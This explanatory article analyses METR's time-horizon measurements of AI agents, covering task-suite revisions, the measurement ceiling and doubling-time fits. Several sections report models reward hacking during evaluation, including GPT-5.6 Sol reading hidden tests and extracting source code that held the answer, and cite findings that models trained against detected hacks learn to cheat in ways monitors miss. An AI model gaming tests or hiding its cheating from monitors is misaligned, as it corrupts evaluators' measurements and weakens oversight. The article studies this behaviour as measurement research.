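So 4% of the runs accounted for more than a quarter of the horizon. Such a small share can have this effect because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. On the curve implied by the model's published horizons, raising the success rate on tasks of 2 hours and 42 minutes from 50% to 57% would lengthen the horizon to 3 hours and 48 minutes.

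There are also few tasks of about that length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite. The 385 runs average about four per task, which gives roughly 55 runs in that range. Seven percentage points of those is about four runs. This only indicates the rough scale, because the real fit uses tasks of every length.

METR did not publish which tasks the 14 runs came from, but most were probably long, since an agent has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily solve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The pattern for o3 also suggests that cheating is more common on long tasks, since every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long. Honest successes are rare on such tasks, so a few false ones can change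 the time horizon estimate substantially. They affect the estimate's upper limit even more, because that limit depends on failures, and successful hacks are counted as successes instead.

In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 95% of the known hacks by other models. At that rate, it would have missed less than one hack here. But the test used only known hacks, and the monitor may do worse on kinds that nobody has noticed. A missed hack stays in the data as a success, which makes the estimate too high.

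### Faulty tasks

METR also read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some were genuine failures, but others were spurious because the task required a tool or permission that the agent didn't have, or because the instructions were ambiguous. METR used this review to draw up its list of seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the model's horizon to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

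METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it covered only failed runs. A faulty task can also let an agent pass too easily, for example if the scoring program accepts an incomplete solution, but a reviewer who reads only failed runs won't find that fault.

Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks of the same length, and three of the passes and three of the failures are due to faults in the tasks. If METR checks only the failures, it removes three tasks and the success rate rises to 10 out of 17, or 59%. If it checked all 20 tasks, it would remove six and the rate would be 7 out of 14, still 50%. The estimate of 3 hours and 28 minutes therefore probably overcorrects, even if all seven tasks are faulty. METR expects more spurious failures remain in the suite and removing them would raise the horizon further, but the same bias would apply.

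METR picked the seven tasks by reading GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, which could have favored that model over GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon rose equally, which suggests that it didn't.

METR also calculated what happens if the hacks count as successes and the seven tasks are left out. The table gives all four combinations.

| Reward hacks | Seven faulty tasks | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
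| Failures | Included | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Failures | Removed | 3 h 28 min | – |
| Successes | Included | about 3 h 48 min | upper limit about 10 h |
| Successes | Removed | about 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17.4 h |

METR's headline figure is the lowest of the four estimates. The most lenient treatment nearly doubles it, but the result stays within the original confidence interval. METR wrote that even this horizon "still seems far from concerning". The upper limit of its confidence interval is 17.4 hours, about three times the original upper limit.

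The two reviews have opposite biases, because looking for hacks can only turn successes into failures, while looking for faults among failed runs can only remove failures. METR applied the first review to its headline figure and used the second as a check. This is defensible, since METR considered the hacks unambiguous, whereas removing tasks because a model failed them is a selective correction. But the headline figure therefore includes some failures that METR considers spurious.

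### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR treated hacks began to matter much more in 2026. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its chart on April 10, but its list of updates did not explain the cheating. The two figures in circulation come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article that relies on an unnamed observer. The article gives the model's horizon as about 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and about 13 hours with successful hacks counted.

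These figures need some caution, because the article reporting them also makes the common mistake of describing the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. If the figures are right, the scoring rule determines whether GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. But GPT-5.4's higher figure counts hacks as successes, while the Claude Opus 4.6 figure follows the usual rule. Only GPT-5.4's 5.7-hour figure follows the same rule and can be fairly compared with it.

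METR published its statement on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. METR's progress report lists the test as a predeployment evaluation, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the model as "yet-to-be-deployed". OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and access to the model's raw reasoning. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had to approve the statement, and METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

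METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with ReAct, its simple scaffold. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR gave three time horizon estimates for the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
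| Count as failures | about 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, compared with a ratio of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, on Smith's figures, 2.3 for GPT-5.4. More cheating explains only part of the larger gap. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed many long tasks without cheating, which kept its curve down even when cheating counted as success. A stronger model has few such failures, and if most of its remaining failures involve cheating, counting them as successes leaves almost nothing to bring the curve down to 50%. The 270-hour figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it is evidence that the fit has failed, not that the model can do tasks of that length.

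The long tasks that most affect METR's horizon estimates may also be the easiest to hack. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell, mostly because of a few RE-Bench tasks. RE-Bench is also where o3 cheated most. If a model cheats on just those few tasks, METR loses much of its evidence about how the model performs on the longest tasks.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust, including the one that follows its standard rule. It instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-run trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Transformer places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos Preview's. The models may rank in that order, but the 11.3-hour estimate is weak evidence for it.

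### What each scoring rule measures

When an agent cheats, METR can't tell whether it would have solved the task honestly, and each rule handles that missing result differently. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three successful hacks. Its success rate is 33% if the hacks count as failures, 67% if METR discards them and 83% if they count as successes. Without cheating, the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of the three attempts it hacked.

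Counting hacks as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of those tasks legitimately. This gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do, and a fairly direct one of how often it does what the user asked under those test conditions. Someone who wants to delegate work needs the second estimate, since code that passes the tests without doing the task is useless to them. The behavior also occurs outside tests. Transformer cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

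This rule mixes ability with willingness to cheat, so two models with the same skills would get different horizons if one cheated more. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so the same model could get a longer horizon with better instructions. In that case, 11.3 hours would understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and for a safety evaluator, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

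Counting hacks as successes assumes that the agent would have solved all of the tasks honestly, which is hardly plausible if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. The resulting estimate is useful mainly for checking whether a conclusion depends on how the hacks are scored. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held even on this assumption, so it didn't depend on how the 14 runs were scored. The same check doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimate of 270 hours is far above the range that the suite can measure. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test also takes skill, which could matter for safety, but the human time for the original task doesn't measure that skill.

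Discarding the hacked attempts makes the success rate too high, because agents tend to cheat when they are stuck and the remaining attempts are mostly those in which they were doing well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left no data on several informative long tasks. The interval's upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Repairing the tasks and running them again would be more informative, because every attempt would then show whether the model can do the work. METR recommends something similar for training, where developers could fix the flaw a model exploited instead of punishing the model. But repairs take time, and a pre-release test may last only two weeks. A capable model may also find another flaw in the repaired task.

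Punishing detected hacks during training could make the measurement problem worse. METR warns that this may teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat more cleverly instead. METR's scoring rule applies only to the hacks METR detects, so if a new model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but hid it better, the undetected hacks would count as successes. Its estimated time horizon would then be higher than Sol's even if it was no better at the tasks.

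## New task suites and the measurement ceiling

METR has to update its task suite because some tasks turn out to be faulty and strong models eventually solve most of the rest, leaving only a handful of failures with which to compare models. It has changed the suite twice, with TH1.1 in January 2026 and the longer tasks of TH2 in November. The January change also shifted the estimates for older models, some by more than half.

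### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR made TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to the 170 in TH1 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept. According to METR, 27 of these got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. The other 102 tasks it kept are unchanged and make up less than half of the 228 in the new suite.

All 73 additions are HCAST tasks that passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper. Most of the revised or removed tasks had a confusing description, a scoring error or a loophole that made reward hacking easy.

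| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of a few seconds) | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled from TH1 to TH1.1, but the number METR had timed people on fell by one. METR estimated how long the other 26 tasks in TH1.1 would take people. The new suite therefore provides more evidence about whether strong models can do long tasks, but not about how long those tasks take people. It also depends less on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks all count as eight hours long and made up half of the long tasks in TH1 but about a sixth in TH1.1.

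METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models with TH1 figures. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

### The same models on both suites

The table shows seven of the re-estimated models, with horizons in minutes. The last two columns give the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval divided by the lower limit, so a smaller number means a more precise estimate.

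| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Upper ÷ lower limit, TH1 | Upper ÷ lower limit, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
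| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The move to the Inspect testing software accounts for a relatively small part of these changes. METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

Staying within the old interval is also an easy test to pass. The interval accounts for the variation from drawing a completely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the old ones, so the estimates should have moved much less than the interval permits.

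In the table, the estimates fell for both versions of GPT-4 and rose for the five later models. GPT-4o, another older model, also had a shorter horizon on the new suite, 6 minutes instead of 9.2 with the same testing software. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers natural when tasks are added without rigid selection criteria. For example, the estimates would move this way if the new tasks of a few minutes were harder for AI than old ones of the same length, and the new tasks of several hours were easier. Repairs to old tasks may also have contributed. A scoring program that rejects correct answers lowers the scores only of models that can find those answers, so fixing it helps strong models most.

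METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts a slight change in what it measures. The switch makes growth since 2023 look about 20% faster and changes the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on TH1 but only 1.5 times as long on TH1.1. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was well ahead of the March version on TH1, but the two are practically level on TH1.1.

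The additional tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 much more precise. The upper limit of its interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times in TH1.1. The intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4 narrowed a little, while those for GPT-4 widened slightly. GPT-5's interval did not narrow, perhaps because its estimate moved up to a range with fewer tasks. The new tasks mostly helped at the top of the range, where METR most needed them, but METR still calls the resulting intervals very wide.

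### How much a few tasks can matter

Small changes to the task suite can move an estimate in that range. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the RE-Bench tasks are removed. METR's Alexander Barry counts 34 public tasks in TH1.1: 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, one SWAA item and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR asks developers not to train on the public tasks.

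Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the difference. The success rate rose from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Claude Opus 4.6 on a task that involves training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, and from 50% to 100% on repairing a language model with scrambled embeddings. On the other two tasks, it rose from 25% to 86% and from 25% to 100%. Outside RE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on one public HCAST task, from 0% to 83%.

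Four of the 228 tasks have this much influence partly because METR's labels put each RE-Bench task in its own family, so the family weights don't reduce their influence. The four tasks are also long, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a flat success curve. If the slope stays the same, its predicted success on a 12-hour task only has to drop from 50% to 42% to shorten the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

Removing the public tasks hardly changes most models' 50% horizons. It changes the 80% horizons more, and many recent models have somewhat shorter 80% horizons on the private tasks alone.

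#### The 14 tasks behind the gains of 2025

*How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong post from December 2025, makes a related criticism of TH1. The best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, but the suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so one more success would raise a model's success rate there by seven percentage points. That increase would lengthen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 40% if its curve depended on that range alone.

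Shash42, who wrote the post, also argues that developers could raise their scores without meaning to. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, but the HCAST paper describes each one. Most of the tasks between about one and a half and three and a half hours long are cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. A company could generate similar practice problems or buy them from a vendor. Shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart, since companies have their own reasons to improve at this work, and OpenAI has been open about doing so with its Codex models. But the chart then measures exactly the skills companies are working on and is less informative about other skills.

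The post's last objection is that the steady growth in horizons may be built into the method. Shash42 took only each model's overall success rate, assumed a slope of 0.7 for every model, and got much the same exponential trend. A commenter illustrated the point with overall success rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 amounts to eight or nine tasks on a suite of 170.

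The replies deal well with the objection about the curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic with a deliberately crude curve and still found exponential growth, though with very wide error bars. Another reader assumed no formula, but estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and kept every length at which 50% was plausible. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider, and the trend was similar.

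The METR employee instead thinks the growth is exponential because models' overall success rates have risen at a roughly steady pace on tasks whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each additional percentage point therefore means tasks that are longer by a constant factor. This depends on longer tasks being harder for models, which METR observed rather than assumed. On this account, the horizon contains little information beyond the overall success rate, and converting that rate into human times turns a modest-looking gain into a doubling.

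The concern about the number of tasks is only partly resolved. The fit uses results from tasks of all lengths, so it never depended on 14 tasks alone. When METR added 73 tasks, the estimates for recent models rose, but they should have fallen if those models were good only at the original tasks. However, the new tasks also come from HCAST and cover the same fields. The similar results on private tasks are evidence that the models didn't memorize answers, but the models may still have been trained heavily on problems of the same type. A co-author of METR's 2025 paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

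Shash42 also expected a model to gain even more by solving the RE-Bench tasks through luck or overfitting. Claude Opus 4.6 did gain a lot from them two months later, although Barry thinks its successes were legitimate.

### Where the suite stops measuring

METR had been looking for the upper limit of its suite since at least November 2025. That month it calculated a horizon of about 10 hours for a hypothetical agent that combines the best results of different models. The figure rose to 15 hours and 35 minutes when METR left out the tasks it considered faulty.

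These figures roughly indicate the measurement ceiling of TH1. To reach a horizon of 10 hours, a single model would have to do about as well as all the existing models combined, and only a few unsolved tasks would remain for measuring how much better a stronger model was. Faulty tasks affect the estimate more near this ceiling. Removing them lengthened the composite agent's horizon by more than half, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which still failed many sound tasks.

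In November 2025 the ceiling was nearly four times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it may not have seemed an urgent problem. But in February 2026 the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 hours, even on the enlarged suite. In its progress report that month, METR wrote that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. In March Cotra found it very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in the range the models had reached. In April the journalist Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

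On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The notice came with this model, so its estimate was presumably near or above that limit. Transformer's later comparison also places it above the 11.3 hours METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is best read as evidence that the model can do many tasks of a full working day or more, though it can't show how much further the model's abilities go.

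The limit is well below 30 hours, the length of the longest task. The table shows why, using a rough calculation of predicted success rates for two hypothetical models with horizons of 16 and 32 hours. Both have the same flat slope as Claude Opus 4.6, about 0.6.

| Human time | Horizon of 16 h | Horizon of 32 h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 84% | 89% |
| 8 h | 60% | 70% |
| 16 h | 50% | 60% |
| 30 h | 41% | 51% |

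The task suite can't reliably distinguish a 16-hour time horizon from a 32-hour one. A model with the longer horizon would solve about three more of the 31 long tasks, a difference of about ten percentage points. Four RE-Bench tasks were enough to separate Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from a much lower one, and the human times for most of the long tasks are estimates.

### Testing models above the ceiling

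For the next Claude models, METR relied on other tests and on information from Anthropic. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find what the model could not do. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

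METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with these tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. This result is weaker than the estimate for GPT-5, which failed enough of METR's own tests for METR to set an upper bound on its abilities.

By September the company's information had become the main source. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with METR's background knowledge of trends and earlier models. METR had ten business days of access, with visible reasoning, and used it for a small number of additional tests:

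- Sunlight asks the agent to do open-ended research and write a report on it.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.
- LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests reasoning about concepts.

None of these is a collection of tasks sorted by how long they take humans, so none gives a time horizon, but they can still show that one model is better than another. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a program or a clear rule can check. METR based this mainly on the model's performance on the Speedrun task and on what Anthropic had reported. "A substantial step" is hard to compare with the earlier estimates, which expressed such a difference as a ratio. Anthropic could also review and edit both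 summaries before METR approved the final version.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a set of METR evaluations of public models, meant to address the measurement ceiling. The evaluations focus on skills relevant to AI research. They include the longer tasks of TH2, so METR can again estimate time horizons for the strongest models, and open-ended tasks that require judgment, which the earlier suites mostly lacked.

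#### Week-long tasks and their human times

TH2 still rates a task by how long it takes people. But Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Measuring such times directly would be very expensive. METR typically had about four people attempt each task in TH1.1. At that rate, 30 tasks of 40 hours each would take 4,800 hours, or well over two years of work for one person. On METR's long tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, so getting four successes per task could take twice as long.

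If the estimates for TH2 are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, most of which were within a factor of four, a task rated at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours. An error shared by all the estimates would be worse, and nobody knows whether experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the time needed for work that takes a week or more.

#### The new estimates

Faisal says that the exponential trend has continued and that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks about a work week long. If that were a 50% horizon, it would be about 40 hours, more than three times the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6.

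That ratio compares results from two different suites, though. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1, which share most of their tasks, and the shift between TH1.1 and TH2 could be larger. GPT-6 Astra is still very likely far ahead. METR could no longer measure the strongest models with tasks of up to 30 hours, and the new models now finish much longer tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues report the estimates with robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. Two outside analyses, both based on METR's earlier methods, suggest that the human times and the tasks themselves matter most. A systematic error in the human times of the size ErnestScribbler tested could shift a 40-hour horizon to as little as 17 hours or as much as 92. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at 30 hours, so a 40-hour horizon also depends on how TH2's own tasks behave.

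Token budgets may matter more as well, given AISI's estimate that a week-long task requires billions of tokens.

#### Tasks that call for judgment

In one open-ended test, models proposed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the proposals useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have improved at designing evaluations, however. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". It is unclear how the newer rating fits with the finding that none of the designs was useful, or with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The bar may be a minimum quality standard that a design can meet without being worth running. The ratings show that the models improved, but not how fast. METR's Matt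 Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Scoring is one difficulty, since METR needs experts to read each answer and they may disagree. The way models are trained may explain part of their weakness. Developers have made much of their progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

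Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable. People disagree about why. The employees' tasks may simply be harder, or models may be worse at work that can't be scored automatically, whatever its length. If the tasks are harder in the same way that longer tasks are, the gap should eventually close as time horizons rise. If judgment is a separate skill, a model could finish a week of programming and still be bad at deciding what to work on next. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks that understanding them fully will take much more work.

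## Reading one model against the long-run trend

In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa wrote that the most important numbers from the 2025 paper were the long-run doubling time and the year in which models would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) if the trend continued unchanged. The paper's method put that year at 2030. He considered the exact horizon of any particular model less important, but public discussion has mostly started from whichever model METR added last.

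### How METR fits the line

Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. Including every release would mix in small, cheap models like o4-mini, which tell us little about the best AI available at the time. For each frontier model they took the logarithm of its 50% horizon and the date on which the developer first announced it, and drew the straight line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points:

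log₂ h = a + d/D

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date counted in days, a sets the height of the line and D is the doubling time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every D days. The paper's estimate of D was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons gave almost the same result, 204 days.

That interval is about ±19%, far narrower than the factor of two in each direction for a single model. Both intervals come from the same bootstrap, but a sample with many easy tasks raises nearly all the horizons together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope much.

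The length of the record also makes the trend's slope less sensitive to error in a single estimate. The paper puts GPT-2 at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes (higher than most of METR's other estimates for o3), which is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. Kwa says the slope would be much the same if GPT-2's horizon were half a second or three seconds.

### Seven months, four months and less

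The long-run doubling time of 207 days is about seven months. Leaving out the older models gives a faster figure. o3 lay significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006), which Kwa and colleagues took as a possible sign that growth had been faster in 2024 and early 2025. Fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days, a little under five months. By January 2026, with another year of releases, the estimate for models since 2024 had fallen to 109 days on the same suite, about three and a half months. "Four months" is a rounded figure for this faster trend. Newsroom America attributes it to METR's original chart, but the headline figure in 2025 was seven months.

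The table lists the estimates from the 2025 paper and from METR's January 2026 release of TH1.1. The last column shows each doubling time as growth per year.

| Models in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
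| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

METR also fitted a trend to the whole period, using TH1.1 estimates where it had them and TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, even though the new suite changed the recent trend. The points followed a straight line slightly less closely than before.

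METR published no intervals for the two fits since 2024, which use the fewest models. The TH1.1 data had only 11 frontier models in all. The claim that time horizons now grow tenfold every year, popular on forums in early 2026, also comes from these fits. Tenfold annual growth matches a doubling time of 109 days, while a doubling time of 89 days gives a factor of 17. The 20-day difference came mostly from new and revised tasks, yet it raises the annual growth factor by more than half. Doubling times are the safer way to quote the trend because they exaggerate such differences less.

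The doubling time circulating for METR's November 2026 update is about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which again means tenfold growth per year. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

### Two models don't make a rate

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, with an estimated horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed 104 days later with 162 minutes. The increase is log₂(162/137), or 0.24 doublings, and 104 divided by 0.24 gives a doubling time of about 430 days. Based on these two results alone, progress would appear to have slowed to half its historical rate.

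METR nevertheless called the newer model on trend, because its estimate lay between METR's two trend lines, the seven-month line and the faster one. This is compatible with the 430-day doubling time, because METR compared one model's estimate with lines fitted to many models, while the 430-day figure depends on the errors in two estimates. If GPT-5's estimate is a little high for its date and its successor's is a little low, growth between them will look slow even though neither is far from the trend.

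GPT-5's estimated horizon was 137 minutes. After 104 days, that would grow to 194 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, or 247 minutes if they doubled every four. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the result rules out neither rate. Even if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the newer model's horizon could be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.8 times GPT-5's. The top of that range corresponds to doubling every four months, and the bottom would mean the newer model has a slightly shorter horizon than GPT-5.

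The choice of starting model matters just as much. Starting from o3 (92 minutes, April 2025), the same calculation gives a doubling time of 266 days instead of 430. The next table repeats the calculation with METR's TH1 estimates of January 2026, which raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to 173 minutes.

| From | To | Horizons | Days between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
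| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 56 and 173 min | 268 | 165 days |
| o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 94 and 173 min | 217 | 247 days |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 138 and 173 min | 104 | 319 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 and 289 min | 109 | 102 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 | 173 and 289 min | 5 | 7 days |

An 11-minute revision shortened the doubling time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 430 days to 319. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after OpenAI's model, the growth rate since GPT-5 went from slower than the long-run trend to about twice as fast. The last row is absurd as a growth rate because it divides the difference between two companies' models, along with a good deal of measurement error, by a very short time.

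More models and a longer period both reduce the problem. If every horizon has an independent error of the same size, the standard error of a slope fitted to 12 models spread evenly over six years is about one-thirtieth that of a slope from two models 104 days apart. Real releases are less evenly spaced, but the advantage is still large.

### What readers made of single figures

Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways. Forecasters have mostly been more careful than the executives and enthusiasts described earlier, but three releases in ten months moved their forecasts in different directions.

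#### o3 and GPT-5

o3's position above the line suggested acceleration. A few months later, GPT-5 looked like evidence against the fastest forecasts. In the LessWrong thread where tdo posted the new figures, one reader pointed to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a curve on which the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. The reader doubted that any model would come close that year. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes in November, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still at only about 70 minutes.

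Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed reading in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He had thought it plausible that companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and reach an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, he calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Progress was faster than before, but he thought the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by a return to near the old rate.

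Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks of work around the start of 2028. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 less, from 50% to 45%, because a year of steady growth had also made him more confident in extrapolating the trend. He calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days on average to reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and he gave that about a one in four chance.

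When a reader suggested that he was overreacting to one model, Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 was not the main reason for his update, and that its release had prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year. Using a new estimate as an occasion to review the year's evidence is better than treating it as conclusive on its own, although the title of his post made the misunderstanding likely.

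#### Claude Opus 4.6

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, that would grow to just under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the guess a little because the recent trend might be faster.

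Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours that month, then at about 12 in early March after correcting its curve fits. That was half the 24 hours predicted for the end of the year, with more than ten months left when the model came out. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach 24 hours by the end of August. Cotra now called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if it was still measurable. Going from 12 hours to 100 in that time requires a doubling every 107 days, almost exactly the rate METR had found for models since 2024.

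The case against the January forecast is weaker if it depends only on the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Alexander Barry got a horizon of a little over 8 hours when he gave all models the same slope. With a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of that length would reach 24 hours on about December 30, which matches Cotra's original median. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time is also consistent with the Opus 4.6 result. Starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 estimate of 3 hours and 34 minutes, it gives 7.5 hours for February 2026, inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

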